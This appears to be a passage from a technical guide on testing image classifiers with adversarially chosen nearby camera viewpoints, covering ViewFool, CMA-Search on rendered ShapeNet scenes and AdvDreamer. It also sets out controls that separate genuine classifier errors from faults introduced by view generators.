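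Dong and colleagues, by contrast, present ImageNet-V, the test set they built with ViewFool, as an out-of-distribution dataset. ViewFool could turn the camera through a full circle around the object, tilt it over a range of 140 degrees and roll it by up to 30 degrees either way. It could also shift the camera by up to an eighth of its starting distance along two axes and a quarter along the third. Some of the views it found show the object upside down or from above, which few people would choose for a photograph.

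The same view can be in-distribution for one training set and out-of-distribution for another. An upside-down chair is out-of-distribution for ImageNet but in-distribution for the rendered scenes of Madan and colleagues, whose training images included every camera roll angle. Real photographs can be out-of-distribution too. Alcorn and colleagues apply the label to internet photographs that show familiar objects in unusual poses.

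### Rendered objects with a known distribution

By using rendered scenes, Madan and colleagues could rule out both photographer bias and errors from a view generator. They took 11 categories from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, with 40 models in each, and rendered every model 1,000 times. This gives 440,000 images, which they round to 0.5 million.

The camera and light settings were drawn at random for each image. The camera's distance from the centre of the scene was drawn uniformly from between 0.5 and 8 units, and its direction from the centre, roll and field of view were also random. The look-at point varied around the object so that the object appeared in different parts of the frame. The lights were 1 to 8 units from the centre, with random sizes and colours. The test images came from the same procedure, so the training and test distributions matched exactly.

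They trained seven networks on these images. Two were designed to ignore two-dimensional shifts of the image. The Anti-Aliased Network blurs its internal feature maps before reducing their resolution, and the Truly Shift Invariant Network adjusts the grid on which it samples them. Three were transformers: the vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and two versions of DeiT, which is meant to need less training data. CMA-Search then started from new images that each network had labelled correctly and varied either the camera or the lights. The table gives the average change over successful searches, as a percentage of the parameter range.

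| Network | Accuracy before the search | Attack rate, camera | Mean camera change | Attack rate, light | Mean light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
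| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

Each attack rate is an average over ten runs of 20 images each. If every run used new images, the sampling error is about three percentage points, which could explain the gap between the two versions of DeiT but not the gap between ResNet18 and ViT.

The experiment removes one popular explanation. If networks failed on nearby views only because photographers favour certain angles, training on evenly sampled angles should have cured them, and it didn't. Protection against flat shifts didn't cure them either, although the two shift-invariant networks had the lowest camera attack rates. Madan and colleagues also looked at where the networks' ordinary test errors lay and found no clear pattern in camera position, roll or field of view. People, by contrast, do worse on upside-down objects and unfamiliar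 angles. (These plots show errors on random test images. They don't show whether the errors found by CMA-Search are equally spread out.)

The accuracy column makes the attack rates less surprising. ResNet18 mislabelled a quarter of the random test images before any search began. If the labels of neighbouring views were independent, ten random views would contain an error 94% of the time. CMA-Search could try about 150 views and succeeded for 71% of the images, so neighbouring views evidently tend to share a label. Across the seven networks, the attack rate rises almost in step as accuracy falls. A high attack rate here therefore largely reflects a network that had not learned the task very well. Errors near most images would be much stronger evidence if the network had 99% accuracy on the same scenes.

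The half a million training images also covered the range of possible views thinly. Each 3D model had 1,000 images. If these were spread evenly over the camera's seven degrees of freedom, a region covering a tenth of the range in each would contain 0.0001 images on average, or 0.004 counting all 40 models in the category. So the nearest training image was usually much further from the starting view than the error that CMA-Search found. The views are in-distribution because the sampling procedure could have produced them, but the networks were trained on hardly any images close to them.

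### Class boundaries or poor regularisation

Madan and colleagues attribute the errors to the geometry of high-dimensional data, in which most points of a class lie close to its boundary. For example, if points are drawn uniformly from a cube with coordinates between −10 and 10, the median distance to the nearest face is 1.3 in five dimensions, 0.07 in 100 and 0.014 in 500. If the network's learned boundary deviates even slightly from the true one, almost every point may have an error close to it.

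They contrast this with poor regularisation, meaning too little use of techniques that discourage a network from learning a needlessly complicated function. The network's output could then have narrow spikes scattered over the whole range of inputs, and a search would find errors by running into one of them. Errors would be near the class boundary under the first explanation, but everywhere under the second.

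Madan and colleagues used artificial data in which each example is a list of numbers. In one class, every number lies between −10 and 10, and in the other, every number lies between 20 and 40. They trained small networks on this task and, apart from two cases with very little training data, searched only networks with an accuracy above 99%. CMA-Search still found a misclassified example within the correct class's range near almost every starting point, until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 numbers per example raised the training set size needed to change this almost a hundredfold. With 500 numbers per example, ten million training examples were not enough.

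They then drew church-window plots, which are flat slices through the many-dimensional space. One axis runs from the starting point towards the error the search found, and the other runs in a random direction at right angles to it. White marks correct labels, red marks errors within the class's range, and black marks points outside that range. Every plot showed a white area, then a single red band, then black. None had scattered red spots, which suggests a misplaced boundary rather than spikes.

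The geometry doesn't make such errors unavoidable, because an empty gap from 10 to 20 separates the two classes in every coordinate. A rule that checks one coordinate and assigns values below 15 to the first class makes no mistakes, and Madan and colleagues note that a decision tree can separate the classes. The points lie close to the edge of their own class but far from the other class, typically about 200 units away in 100 dimensions.

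A more likely explanation is that training allows the network's boundary to fall in many places. The average of 100 coordinates is almost always close to 0 in the first class and close to 30 in the second, so a network that switched labels at an average of 5 would make practically no errors on random test points. But the cube also contains points with an average above 5, and a search can find them. These points are possible under the distribution, but they turn up in fewer than one random draw in 10¹⁸.

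The effect of the starting weights fits this account. Madan and colleagues took one network that resisted the search in 20 dimensions and repeated its training, changing one thing at a time. The average attack rate was 22% with a new random order of training examples, 8% with newly drawn training data, and 99% with new starting weights. The geometry was the same in all these runs, so whether the errors appear must depend on something about the solution that training reached.

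Madan and colleagues conclude that better regularisation would not prevent such errors, but this seems doubtful for the artificial data. A method that keeps the boundary as far as possible from both classes would put it near an average of 15, where it could not cut into either class. Training the same networks with a penalty that favours such a boundary would test this directly.

For images, the evidence for the boundary explanation is weaker still. Madan and colleagues could not draw church-window plots for the rendered objects, because nobody knows exactly where images of chairs end and images of tables begin. The remaining evidence is that in-distribution errors exist, which is consistent with both explanations. Madan and colleagues also report that the search works on artificial data with as few as five dimensions, where points are not especially close to an edge.

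Later work has questioned whether real images meet the assumptions of the underlying theories. Several of these theories assume that each class is spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much of that space real classes occupy. They enclosed the images of each class in a box and expressed its volume as exp(−*λn*), where *n* is the number of values in an image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average *λ* rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the classes take up a rapidly shrinking share of the space. (To have enough images for the calculation, they added many altered copies of each photograph, so the exact values are rough.)

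One theory gives a lower bound on the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within a mean squared error of *γ*. With a class confined to such a box, the bound becomes

*P* ≥ 1 − exp(−*n*(π*γ* − *λ*)) / (2π√(*nγ*))

For large *n*, the bound is informative only if π*γ* is greater than *λ*. With *λ* = 0.80, *γ* has to exceed 0.25, which corresponds to a typical error of half the brightness range at every pixel. The attacks in the study needed a *γ* of roughly 10⁻⁴ or less, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

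Yet adversarial noise became easier to find as resolution increased. The distortion needed to fool a CLIP-based classifier on 90% of the seed images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. They studied pixel noise, so the result bears on the general theory but only indirectly on camera movement.

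Errors on photographs may have a further explanation. According to *NatADiff* (2025), researchers believe that natural test errors arise when a classifier relies on misleading cues from the context rather than on the object. For instance, a change of viewpoint could reveal a patch of lawn beside a tractor, and a classifier that associates lawn with lawn mowers could then mislabel the tractor. This can't explain the errors on rendered objects, which all had the same background.

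### How small the camera movements were

The average camera change of 1.83% for ResNet18 is a percentage of the whole parameter range, so it can be a large move for a camera close to the centre of the scene. Madan and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the old and new camera settings and divided it by the range of the camera parameters. With distances of up to 8 units in every direction, each position coordinate runs from −8 to 8, a range of 16 units. On that reading, 1.83% is 0.29 units, which is 4% of the distance to the centre for a camera 8 units away and 59% for one 0.5 units away.

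A photographer would notice how far the camera moved relative to its distance from the subject. The 2021 version gives camera coordinates for four example pairs, from which readers can calculate this ratio.

| Camera before | Camera after | Movement (units) | Share of a 16-unit range | Share of distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.44, −0.10, 0.78) | (1.48, −0.09, 0.84) | 0.07 | 0.5% | 4.4% |
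| (−1.32, −0.65, −0.68) | (−1.25, −0.72, −0.69) | 0.10 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| (0.38, 0.90, 1.29) | (0.37, 1.00, 1.32) | 0.10 | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| (−1.15, 0.97, −0.79) | (−0.95, 1.30, −0.89) | 0.40 | 2.5% | 23.5% |

For a subject two metres away, these movements are steps of 9, 12, 13 and 47 cm. Someone might take any of the first three without thinking, while the last is closer to the distance between two people standing side by side. All four exceed the limit that would suit a test on photographs, which is 2% of the distance to the nearest surface. For photographs, the in-distribution claim becomes weaker as the step grows, because it relies on the photographer argument. The claim for the rendered scenes doesn't depend on the size of the step, because the training images cover the whole range.

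The coordinates also raise doubts about the scale. All four cameras start between 1.6 and 1.7 units from the centre, which would be very unlikely if distances were uniform between 0.5 and 8. The examples may therefore come from a narrower range of distances than the printed one. If so, the 1.83% figure may also refer to a different range.

In the last pair, the look-at point also moved by 0.59 units, and one of its coordinates reached 0.97. The published sampling rule ties the look-at point to the camera's position by a factor of 0.3, but its exact form is unclear. It may limit each coordinate to 0.3 times the camera's distance from the centre, and all four starting views meet this condition. The limit for this view would then be 0.55, which would put the view outside the training distribution. Anyone repeating the experiment should check each returned view against the sampling ranges, which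 takes one line of code.

### Tests for a set of generated views

No check can confirm that generated views are in-distribution for photographs, but a tester can look for evidence that they differ from ordinary photographs. The most direct way is to train a second classifier, called a detector, to tell the two apart. If it does no better than guessing on pictures it has not seen, the two sets are at least hard to distinguish.

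The accuracy of the best possible detector also limits how much any classifier's error rate can differ between the two sets. If that accuracy is *A* on an equal mixture of both sets, the error rates differ by at most 2*A* − 1, or four percentage points when *A* = 0.52. This limit applies to random views from a random sample of photographs, including photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Errors found by a search will always differ from ordinary photographs, because the search chose them for being misclassified. And if errors make up only 0.1% of the generated views, all of them could come from the small part of the set that differs.

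Detectors often pick up irrelevant details. For example, a detector can learn to recognise the slight softness that comes from blending pixels, even if that softness never affects a label. The tester can remove this cue by shifting the real photographs by half a pixel with the same blending method and saving the real and generated images in the same file format. It is harder to rule out that a weak detector has missed a real difference, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit for *A*.

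A tester can use an already trained network, with no new training, to compare each generated view's features with those of the nearest training images, as in the typicality score of Azulay and Weiss. The tester also scores real photographs that the network has not seen. A generated view that scores lower than 99% of these photographs is probably unusual. If it also scores much lower than the photograph it was generated from, this suggests that the movement or the generator made it unusual.

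*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that such scores can mislead because they measure whether a picture produces unusual features in a particular network, not whether it comes from the training distribution. For example, if the generator distorts a macaque and the tested classifier computes normal baboon features from the view, the view will appear in-distribution. Using features from a different network reduces this problem, but those features may not capture the details in which the generated view differs. Scores based on the classifier's confidence are even less suitable, because CMA-Search selects views for low confidence.

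Some generative models assign a probability density, or likelihood, to any picture. A tester could train one on ImageNet and compare the likelihoods of generated views and real photographs. The result depends on how well the model has learned the distribution, and small pixel details affect it more than the picture's content does. Smooth, simple pictures often get higher likelihoods than the model's own training images, so a blurred view might score as more typical than a real photograph.

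Even an exact likelihood would not be enough to determine whether a generated view is in-distribution. In the artificial data of Madan and colleagues, every point of a class has the same density, including points whose coordinates average above 5, which almost never occur.

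## Separating classifier errors from faults in the generated image

Because a search for classifier errors also favours the generator's worst pictures, the tester has to separate the two before blaming the classifier.

### Blurred pictures and fainter faults

Madan and colleagues mention no measurement of blur for the ImageNet views they left out as blurred, so they probably judged by eye. They also don't report how many views they left out. The omission hardly matters if one search in fifty ended in a blurred picture, but if most did, the multiplane model worked poorly on ImageNet, and the pictures that passed as sharp are suspect too.

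A rule fixed in advance would avoid both problems. For instance, the tester could reject any view whose average difference between neighbouring pixels is less than 80% of the original photograph's, and log every rejection. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but others can repeat the test with it.

Some faults are too faint for a person or a sharpness rule to detect. *Allegory of the Cave* (Päivänsalo, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial noise lowered CLIP's accuracy on CO3D photographs from 80.6% to 3.6% without changing any pixel value by more than 3.1% of the brightness range. A good view generator's typical pixel error is larger, about 4%, but most of these errors are harmless because they aren't designed to fool a classifier. CMA-Search also has much less freedom than an attacker, because it can only choose among a hundred or so finished pictures, while an attacker can adjust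 about 150,000 pixel values in a small image. Faint faults may therefore explain few of the errors CMA-Search finds, but nobody can tell how few by looking at the pictures.

Software testers have the same difficulty with other kinds of generated images. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied five generators on three classification tasks, with 220 human judges. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. An image can be valid without being realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look very odd and still be recognisable.

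Two automatic checkers accepted 84% of the generated images as valid. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on the classifier's training images rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that an image is invalid. The checkers agreed with people in 78% of cases but had trouble with datasets rich in visual features, a description that fits ImageNet. Some valid images also no longer matched the original image's label.

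A test with nearby views should require more of a generated image than that its subject is still recognisable. A macaque with repainted fur meets that requirement, but a photographer could not have taken that picture from the nearby viewpoint.

### How AdvDreamer works

AdvDreamer has the most developed safeguard for tests that start from a single photograph. Ruan, Liu and colleagues built the system to test vision-language models, which take in both images and text. They described it in *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024), which they presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. The system moves the object in the photograph and leaves the camera where it is.

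A segmentation model first cuts out the main object, and a diffusion model fills the hole in the background. TripoSR, a neural network, then reconstructs the object in 3D from the single image. AdvDreamer rotates, shifts and resizes the 3D object according to six numbers (yaw, pitch, roll, horizontal shift, vertical shift and scale) and renders it. Finally, another diffusion model places the rendered object in front of the background and adjusts shadows and occlusions.

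Each of these steps can damage the picture. When Ruan and colleagues ran a search without further restrictions, it often ended in distorted shapes or physically implausible scenes. They say this happened because generative models don't handle every object well and because a bad picture tends to mislead the tested model simply because it is bad.

They therefore trained a naturalness model to score pictures during the search. To make its training data, they randomly moved objects in ImageNet photographs and synthetic images. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, gave each result two scores from 0 to 4, one for visual realism (blur, odd colours and meaningless patches) and one for physical plausibility (floating objects and shadows that don't fit the light). Volunteers then checked and corrected the scores. The main paper gives the number of images as 120,000, but the supplement gives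 it as 100,000.

The naturalness model predicts the two scores from DINOv2 features. Ruan and colleagues preferred DINOv2 to CLIP because DINOv2 was trained without language, so its features should reflect the quality of a picture more than how well the picture matches a caption. Using DINOv2 also makes the naturalness model less likely to share the weaknesses of the CLIP-like models under test.

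The search uses CMA-ES to find a Gaussian distribution over the six numbers that maximises

E[−log *p*(*y* | *X*′) + ½(*R* + *P*)]

Here *X*′ is the new picture, *p*(*y* | *X*′) is the probability that the tested model gives to the correct label *y*, and *R* and *P* are the scores for realism and plausibility. (The paper prints the naturalness term with a minus sign, which would reward implausible pictures. Anyone who reimplements the method should reverse it.)

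In each generation, AdvDreamer picks the ten candidates with the lowest *p*, keeps the five most natural of these, and moves the Gaussian towards them. It stops after 15 generations, which take about 17 minutes per photograph on an RTX 3090 graphics card. The naturalness score only ranks the ten candidates, so if all ten are badly damaged, the Gaussian still moves towards five damaged pictures. A minimum naturalness score would prevent this.

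### Testing the naturalness model

Ruan and colleagues measured the naturalness model's contribution by running the search with and without it against OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an openly available CLIP-type model. They used GPT-4o to score the resulting images.

| Search | OpenCLIP accuracy | Visual realism (0–4) | Physical plausibility (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without naturalness model | 48.6% | 1.60 | 1.39 |
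| With naturalness model | 54.0% | 2.52 | 2.57 |

The images became much more plausible, but OpenCLIP's accuracy rose by only 5.4 points, so most of its errors evidently didn't depend on the crudest faults in the images. However, GPT-4o, which judged the images, had also supplied the first draft of the naturalness model's training scores, so training and judging used nearly the same standard. Faults that GPT-4o overlooks would not appear in either score.

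The comparison with human judges is less encouraging. According to the supplement to *AdvDreamer Unveils*, the naturalness model's scores were within one point of volunteers' scores in 67.82% of cases on a test with 175 images, compared with 64.94% for GPT-4o, a difference of about five images. Agreement within one point is a lenient measure on a five-point scale. If the volunteers had used all five scores equally often, a rater who always gave the middle score would have been within one point 60% of the time. The paper nonetheless describes the model as highly aligned with human evaluation.

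The model did better on held-out images from its own dataset, where it predicted the exact score 75% of the time. It may have learned GPT-4o's scoring habits better than human judgement, even though volunteers had corrected the training data. It is clearly faster than people, though. It scored the test images in about five seconds, while people took 43 minutes, which is too long to repeat in every generation of a search.

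The supplement also gives naturalness scores for real photographs of objects in unusual poses, which received 3.0 to 3.3 on the two scales. AdvDreamer's pictures received 2.7 and 2.9, and ViewFool's NeRF renderings received 2.0 and 2.1. AdvDreamer comes fairly close to photographs, but the scores appear to come from the same naturalness model that guided its search. A search that optimises a model's score tends to find pictures that the model rates too highly, so scores from an independent judge would be more convincing.

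### AdvDreamer's results

For the classification test, Ruan and colleagues used 300 photographs from 30 ImageNet categories. They compared accuracy on the untouched photographs with accuracy after random moves and with two results of the search: the average over ten pictures drawn from the final Gaussian, and the single picture at its centre. The table gives accuracy for two of the six classifiers they tested, and for GPT-4o on questions about a separate set of photographs.

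| Model | Untouched | Random moves | Search, average of ten | Search, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 84.0% | 57.0% | 52.2% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 50.3% |

At the centre of the Gaussian, the three OpenCLIP models lost 78 to 80 percentage points and the two BLIP-2 models lost 65. According to the paper's introduction, the best commercial models declined by close to 50%. GPT-4o's decline was about that large on some measures of caption quality. For example, its score on SPICE, which compares the contents of a caption with those of human captions, fell from 14.2 to 7.3 on one dataset. Its accuracy on questions fell by 25 points, or a third. Ruan and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's internals, so they ran the search for it on a CLIP model. Newer models have superseded all of these, so the figures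 are weak evidence about current systems.

Random moves account for much of the loss. OpenCLIP lost 35 points under random moves, and searching raised the average loss only to 44. For GPT-4o, random moves caused 19 of the 25 points lost. The drop from 54% to 18% at the centre is more striking, but its cause is uncertain. Ruan and colleagues see it as evidence of extremely vulnerable points, though a badly generated image would also produce an isolated low point.

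Errors shared by several models don't show whether the classifiers or the generated images are at fault. Images found by a search on OpenCLIP lowered the accuracy of SigLIP, a related model, from 95.3% to 34.0%. Ruan and colleagues attribute such results to weaknesses that the models share because their training images lack certain poses. But if view synthesis mangled a coffeepot, the image would also mislead every model.

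The best evidence that faults in the generated images don't fully explain the classifier's errors comes from real objects. Ruan and colleagues photographed 12 traffic and household objects, used AdvDreamer to search for poses that cause misclassification, and then reproduced those poses on video. OpenCLIP labelled all of the original photographs correctly, none of the generated images, and 51.3% of the 3,807 video frames. The poses are therefore difficult even in real footage, but faults in the generated images may explain part of the gap between the generated images and the video. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the data and fluctuations in the camera settings.

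Accuracy also varied widely between objects. OpenCLIP recognised the shoe in 100% of frames and the laptop in 99.5%, but the fire truck in only 1% and the water jug in none. With 12 objects, replacing two or three could change the average considerably. The experiment also lacks videos of the same objects in random poses, which would have shown whether the poses found by the search were unusually hard.

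AdvDreamer's results can't replace a test of small camera movements. Its search could turn the object through a full circle, tilt it by 20 degrees and roll it by 10 degrees either way, and make it half or one and a half times as large. Many of the resulting pictures show a side of the object that TripoSR generated without an image of it. The background also stays still, as if someone had turned the object on the spot, so the pictures lack the parallax that a moving camera would cause. A tester could narrow the range, because moving a camera 5 cm sideways from two metres away changes the viewing angle by only 1.4 degrees.

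### Zero movement

The easiest control is to generate a view from the original camera position and classify the result. Because the perspective is the same, any change in the predicted label comes from the generator. AdvDreamer's random moves can't be used as this control, because they combine the effect of turning the object with the effects of cutting it out, reconstructing it and pasting it back.

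Päivänsalo and colleagues effectively ran this control on TripoSR, the reconstruction network in AdvDreamer, while studying a defence against adversarial noise. The defence rebuilds the object in 3D and renders it from the original viewpoint. On clean images, this alone lowered CLIP's accuracy considerably.

| Test images | Original photograph | Rebuilt with TripoSR, same viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
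| CO3D, 50 everyday categories | 80.6% | 62.9% |
| Caltech101, 101 categories | 90.3% | 75.7% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| CUB, "bird" against five other labels | 100.0% | 99.5% |

They had also removed the backgrounds, which accounts for some of the loss, and AdvDreamer restores them. Still, a loss of 15 to 23 points without any movement suggests that the pipeline caused part of the 35-point loss OpenCLIP showed under random moves. The last two rows use the same bird photographs. The rebuilt birds are still obviously birds, but many have lost the details that identify the species. Fine-grained ImageNet categories, such as dog breeds, are likely to lose identifying details too.

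Rendering without moving the camera is a weaker control for generators that shift the photograph's own pixels. With a multiplane image, rendering from the original position requires no warping and reveals no hidden areas. Wherever the front layer is opaque, the formula for the layers' colours reproduces the photograph exactly, even if the depth is very wrong. Blur, repeated edges and bent shapes appear only when the camera moves.

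A round trip is a better control for these generators. The tester generates the view from 5 cm to the right, feeds it back into the generator, and requests the view from 5 cm to the left. The resulting image shows the original perspective but has gone through the generator twice. If the classifier still labels it correctly, ordinary blurring and warping are probably not enough to mislead it. The round trip doesn't test the strip of background that the generator invented beside the object, because the object mostly covers that strip in the final image.

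### Random moves and a second generator

For each error, the tester can also generate views from random positions at the same distance from the original camera. Suppose the search found an error after moving the camera 4 cm. If the classifier also fails on 30 of 50 random 4 cm movements, the search contributed little, and either the generator or the classifier has a general problem at that distance, though the failure rate alone does not show which.

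Comparing the quality of the two sets is more informative. If people notice damage in 2% of the random views but in 10% of the views the search returned, the search has been selecting faults. The comparison works only with movements of equal length, since longer movements damage pictures more.

The second generator should fail in different ways from the first. Splatting methods mostly distort shapes, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while diffusion methods tend to change textures. If the classifier makes the same error on images from both kinds of method, a distorted shape or changed texture is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

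If SplatDiff is the second generator, it should use a different depth estimator from the first, or both will make the same depth errors. Even then, the two generators' faults won't be fully independent, because all such generators have difficulty with mirrors, thin chair legs and fur. Their scales may also differ, so the tester should match how many pixels the subject shifts rather than the nominal distance in centimetres.

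This control also rejects some genuine classifier errors. CMA-Search stops as soon as the label changes, often where two labels are almost tied. The second generator never produces an identical picture, and a tiny difference can restore the correct label. To keep more of the genuine errors, the tester can continue the first search until the wrong label leads by a clear margin, such as 0.2 in probability.

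### Labels from people who haven't seen the original

Moving the camera can change what the image shows. A twig may now cover a bird's face, or the generator may have turned a rifle's stock into something else. People have to judge whether the original label still applies. They should do this without seeing the original photograph, because someone who knows it shows a hamster is likely to see a hamster even in a smeared image.

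The tester can show each view to several people and let them choose from a short list that contains the original label, the classifier's answer, a few other categories and "can't tell". The tester should also mix in unmarked real photographs to measure how often people choose wrongly on undamaged pictures, which may be quite often for macaques and baboons. Nobody should see two views of the same scene.

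This procedure establishes the correct label, but it can't rule out faults too faint for people to see. A picture can also look artificial to everyone and still lead to a genuine classifier error. Asking people separately whether the picture looks damaged keeps that judgement apart from their choice of label.

### Pictures with more than one correct label

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects that have their own categories. If a photograph of a dining room is labelled "chair", "table" may be just as correct. In one of the image pairs that Madan and colleagues published, the classifier's answer changed from chair to table. If both objects are in the picture, the classifier has only switched between two correct answers. Moving the camera sideways can easily cause this by bringing more of the table into the frame.

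People should therefore mark every label that applies to the generated view, and the tester should count an error only if the classifier's answer is not among them. If the classifier switches between two correct labels, that may still be worth recording as instability. Such switches matter for a photo library that sorts each picture into one folder, but much less for a system that only has to detect whether furniture is in the way.

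Overlapping names cause the same problem with a single object. AdvDreamer's 30 categories include coffee mug, coffeepot, jug and beaker, as well as crate, carton and chest. Its physical experiment seems to include an example. Ruan and colleagues tested the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 on the videos, along with OpenCLIP. LLaVA-1.5 never chose "water jug" from a list of options for the frames that showed one, but it answered a true-or-false question correctly for 99.5% of the same frames. It did not simply answer "true" every time, since it scored below 1% on the same kind of question for the fire truck and the traffic light. LLaVA-1.5 apparently treated "water jug" as a correct name for the object but ranked another name higher when given a list.

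To see how much overlapping names matter, the tester can group similar categories and count only errors that cross from one group to another. Classifying a macaque as a baboon would then no longer count as an error, but classifying a hamster as a sweet pepper still would. The grouped count shouldn't replace the original one, because an ImageNet classifier is meant to distinguish macaques from baboons.

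With rendered scenes, a tester can leave out any second object that has a label. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) describes a dataset in which other objects partly cover the main one. These objects don't belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so they can't be a second correct answer, although a network may still associate them with a category. For photographs, the nearest equivalent is to choose starting pictures in which people find only one labelled object. Ruan and colleagues did something similar by choosing photographs with clear, well-defined objects. Choosing such photographs makes errors easier to interpret but leaves out the cluttered scenes that make photographs realistic.

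### A worked count

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester starts with 200 photographs that a classifier labels correctly. For 80 of them, the search finds a nearby view that the classifier mislabels, so the raw attack rate is 40%.

| Control | Views removed | Errors left | Photographs left | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| Label already wrong at zero movement | 10 | 70 | 190 | 37% |
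| People can't name the object or reject the original label | 6 | 64 | 190 | 34% |
| People accept the classifier's answer as well | 9 | 55 | 190 | 29% |
| Second generator's view gets a correct label | 20 | 35 | 190 | 18% |

The ten photographs that fail at zero movement are excluded from both columns, because the classifier never correctly labelled this generator's starting view of them. The other controls remove the error but keep the photograph and count it as a failed search.

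The last row needs the most caution. Some of its 20 views probably contain faults of the first generator, and others are genuine classifier errors close to a tie. The tester can't tell how many there are of each, so it is better to give both figures, 29% with these views and 18% without them. Neither figure is a strict limit, because both generators may share a fault in some of the remaining 35 views, and the search may have stopped at a damaged picture when a genuine error lay a centimetre further on.

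The tester can correct the second problem by continuing the search whenever an automatic control rejects a view. The zero-movement check can run before the search, and the second generator can check each candidate error as the search finds it. People then need to look only at the views that pass. However, a search that includes a control will tend to find the faults that the control misses, so at least one control should stay outside the search.

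To check whether the search selects for faulty images, the tester generates ten random movements for each of the 70 photographs in the second row, each as long as the movement that caused the error. People reject the label or can't recognise the object in 7 of these 700 views (1%), compared with 6 of the 70 views that the search returned (9%). The search has clearly selected for views that no longer show the object properly, and some of the remaining errors may come from milder versions of the same faults.

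## Confirming errors with real images

The controls in the previous section can make a generator fault less likely but can't rule it out. A photograph taken from the viewpoint the search returned is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a view generator. If the classifier also mislabels the photograph, and people still accept the original label, the error is genuine.

Testers can almost never rephotograph the scene in an ImageNet picture from the new viewpoint. The pictures come from the web, usually without any record of where the camera stood. Even if a tester found the place, an animal in the picture would have moved and the light would have changed. Testers therefore have to confirm errors with other material. The largest published comparison uses digital objects, which a computer can render correctly from any side.

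### ViewFool on digital objects

Dong and colleagues made this comparison to test ViewFool, their search for whole distributions of bad viewpoints. They took 100 textured 3D models of ImageNet objects from BlenderKit, an online library. They fitted a NeRF to 100 images of each model, taken from the upper hemisphere around it, and ViewFool searched the NeRF's views. They then gave the classifier two pictures from the centre of the distribution ViewFool found, one the NeRF's view and the other what they call the real image.

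The "real" images must be renders of the original 3D models, because no camera can photograph an object that exists only as a file. Dong and colleagues also ran ViewFool on ten ordinary videos and say they could not obtain real images from the viewpoints it found because they had no 3D models of those scenes, which supports this reading. "Reference image" is therefore a better name. Comparing a reference image with the NeRF's render isolates the NeRF's faults well, but both are computer-generated.

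| Classifier | Camera change | Error on generated view | Error on reference image | Generated errors without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Translation | 67% | 46% | At least 21 of 67 |
| ResNet-50 | Rotation | 96% | 92% | At least 4 of 96 |
| ResNet-50 | Both | 98% | 91% | At least 7 of 98 |
| ViT-B/16 | Translation | 59% | 32% | At least 27 of 59 |
| ViT-B/16 | Rotation | 91% | 85% | At least 6 of 91 |
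| ViT-B/16 | Both | 92% | 88% | At least 4 of 92 |

With 100 objects and one viewpoint for each, every percentage point is one object. The last column is the difference between the two error rates, which is a minimum because the classifier may have mislabelled some objects only in the reference image.

The error rates also include objects that the classifier gets wrong from ordinary viewpoints. On the images that Dong and colleagues used to fit the NeRFs, ResNet-50 was wrong 19% of the time and ViT-B/16 21%. Over this baseline, translation raised ResNet-50's error by 48 points on the generated views but by only 27 on the reference images. For ViT-B/16, the increases were 38 and 11 points. With translation and rotation together, the increases were nearly as large on the reference images as on the generated views (72 versus 79 points for ResNet-50, and 67 versus 71 for ViT-B/16).

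The baseline is only a rough guide for the translation trials, because they kept the viewing angle fixed while the baseline images came from all over the hemisphere. Random camera movements within the same limits are a closer comparison. With these, ResNet-50 mislabelled 38% of the NeRF's views and ViT-B/16 mislabelled 26%. Dong and colleagues report no reference images for these random positions. If reference images there had the same error rates as the NeRF's views, searching would have added only eight percentage points to ResNet-50's error on reference images and six to ViT-B/16's.

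### Weak agreement under translation

Agreement is weakest for translation, the only change that the multiplane model in the ImageNet experiment could make. This is more likely because rotation exposes so many genuine errors that a faulty picture rarely changes the count than because the NeRF draws shifted views worse than rotated ones. With translation alone, ResNet-50 labelled 54 reference images correctly, and the generated view misled it for at least 21 of those objects, or 39%. With both kinds of movement, it labelled only nine correctly, and the generated view misled it for at least seven. Nine objects are very few, but they give no sign that the NeRF's views were more trustworthy under rotation.

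If so, the share of false alarms should grow as genuine errors become scarcer. ViewFool's camera shifts could reach a quarter of the starting distance, far more than the 2% suggested earlier for photographs. Genuine errors should be rarer within the smaller range. But smaller shifts also reduce the generator's faults, and the published figures don't show whether these decrease faster than genuine errors. So ViewFool's result for ResNet-50, where the reference images confirmed at most 46 of the 67 errors, can't serve as a correction factor for a test on ImageNet.

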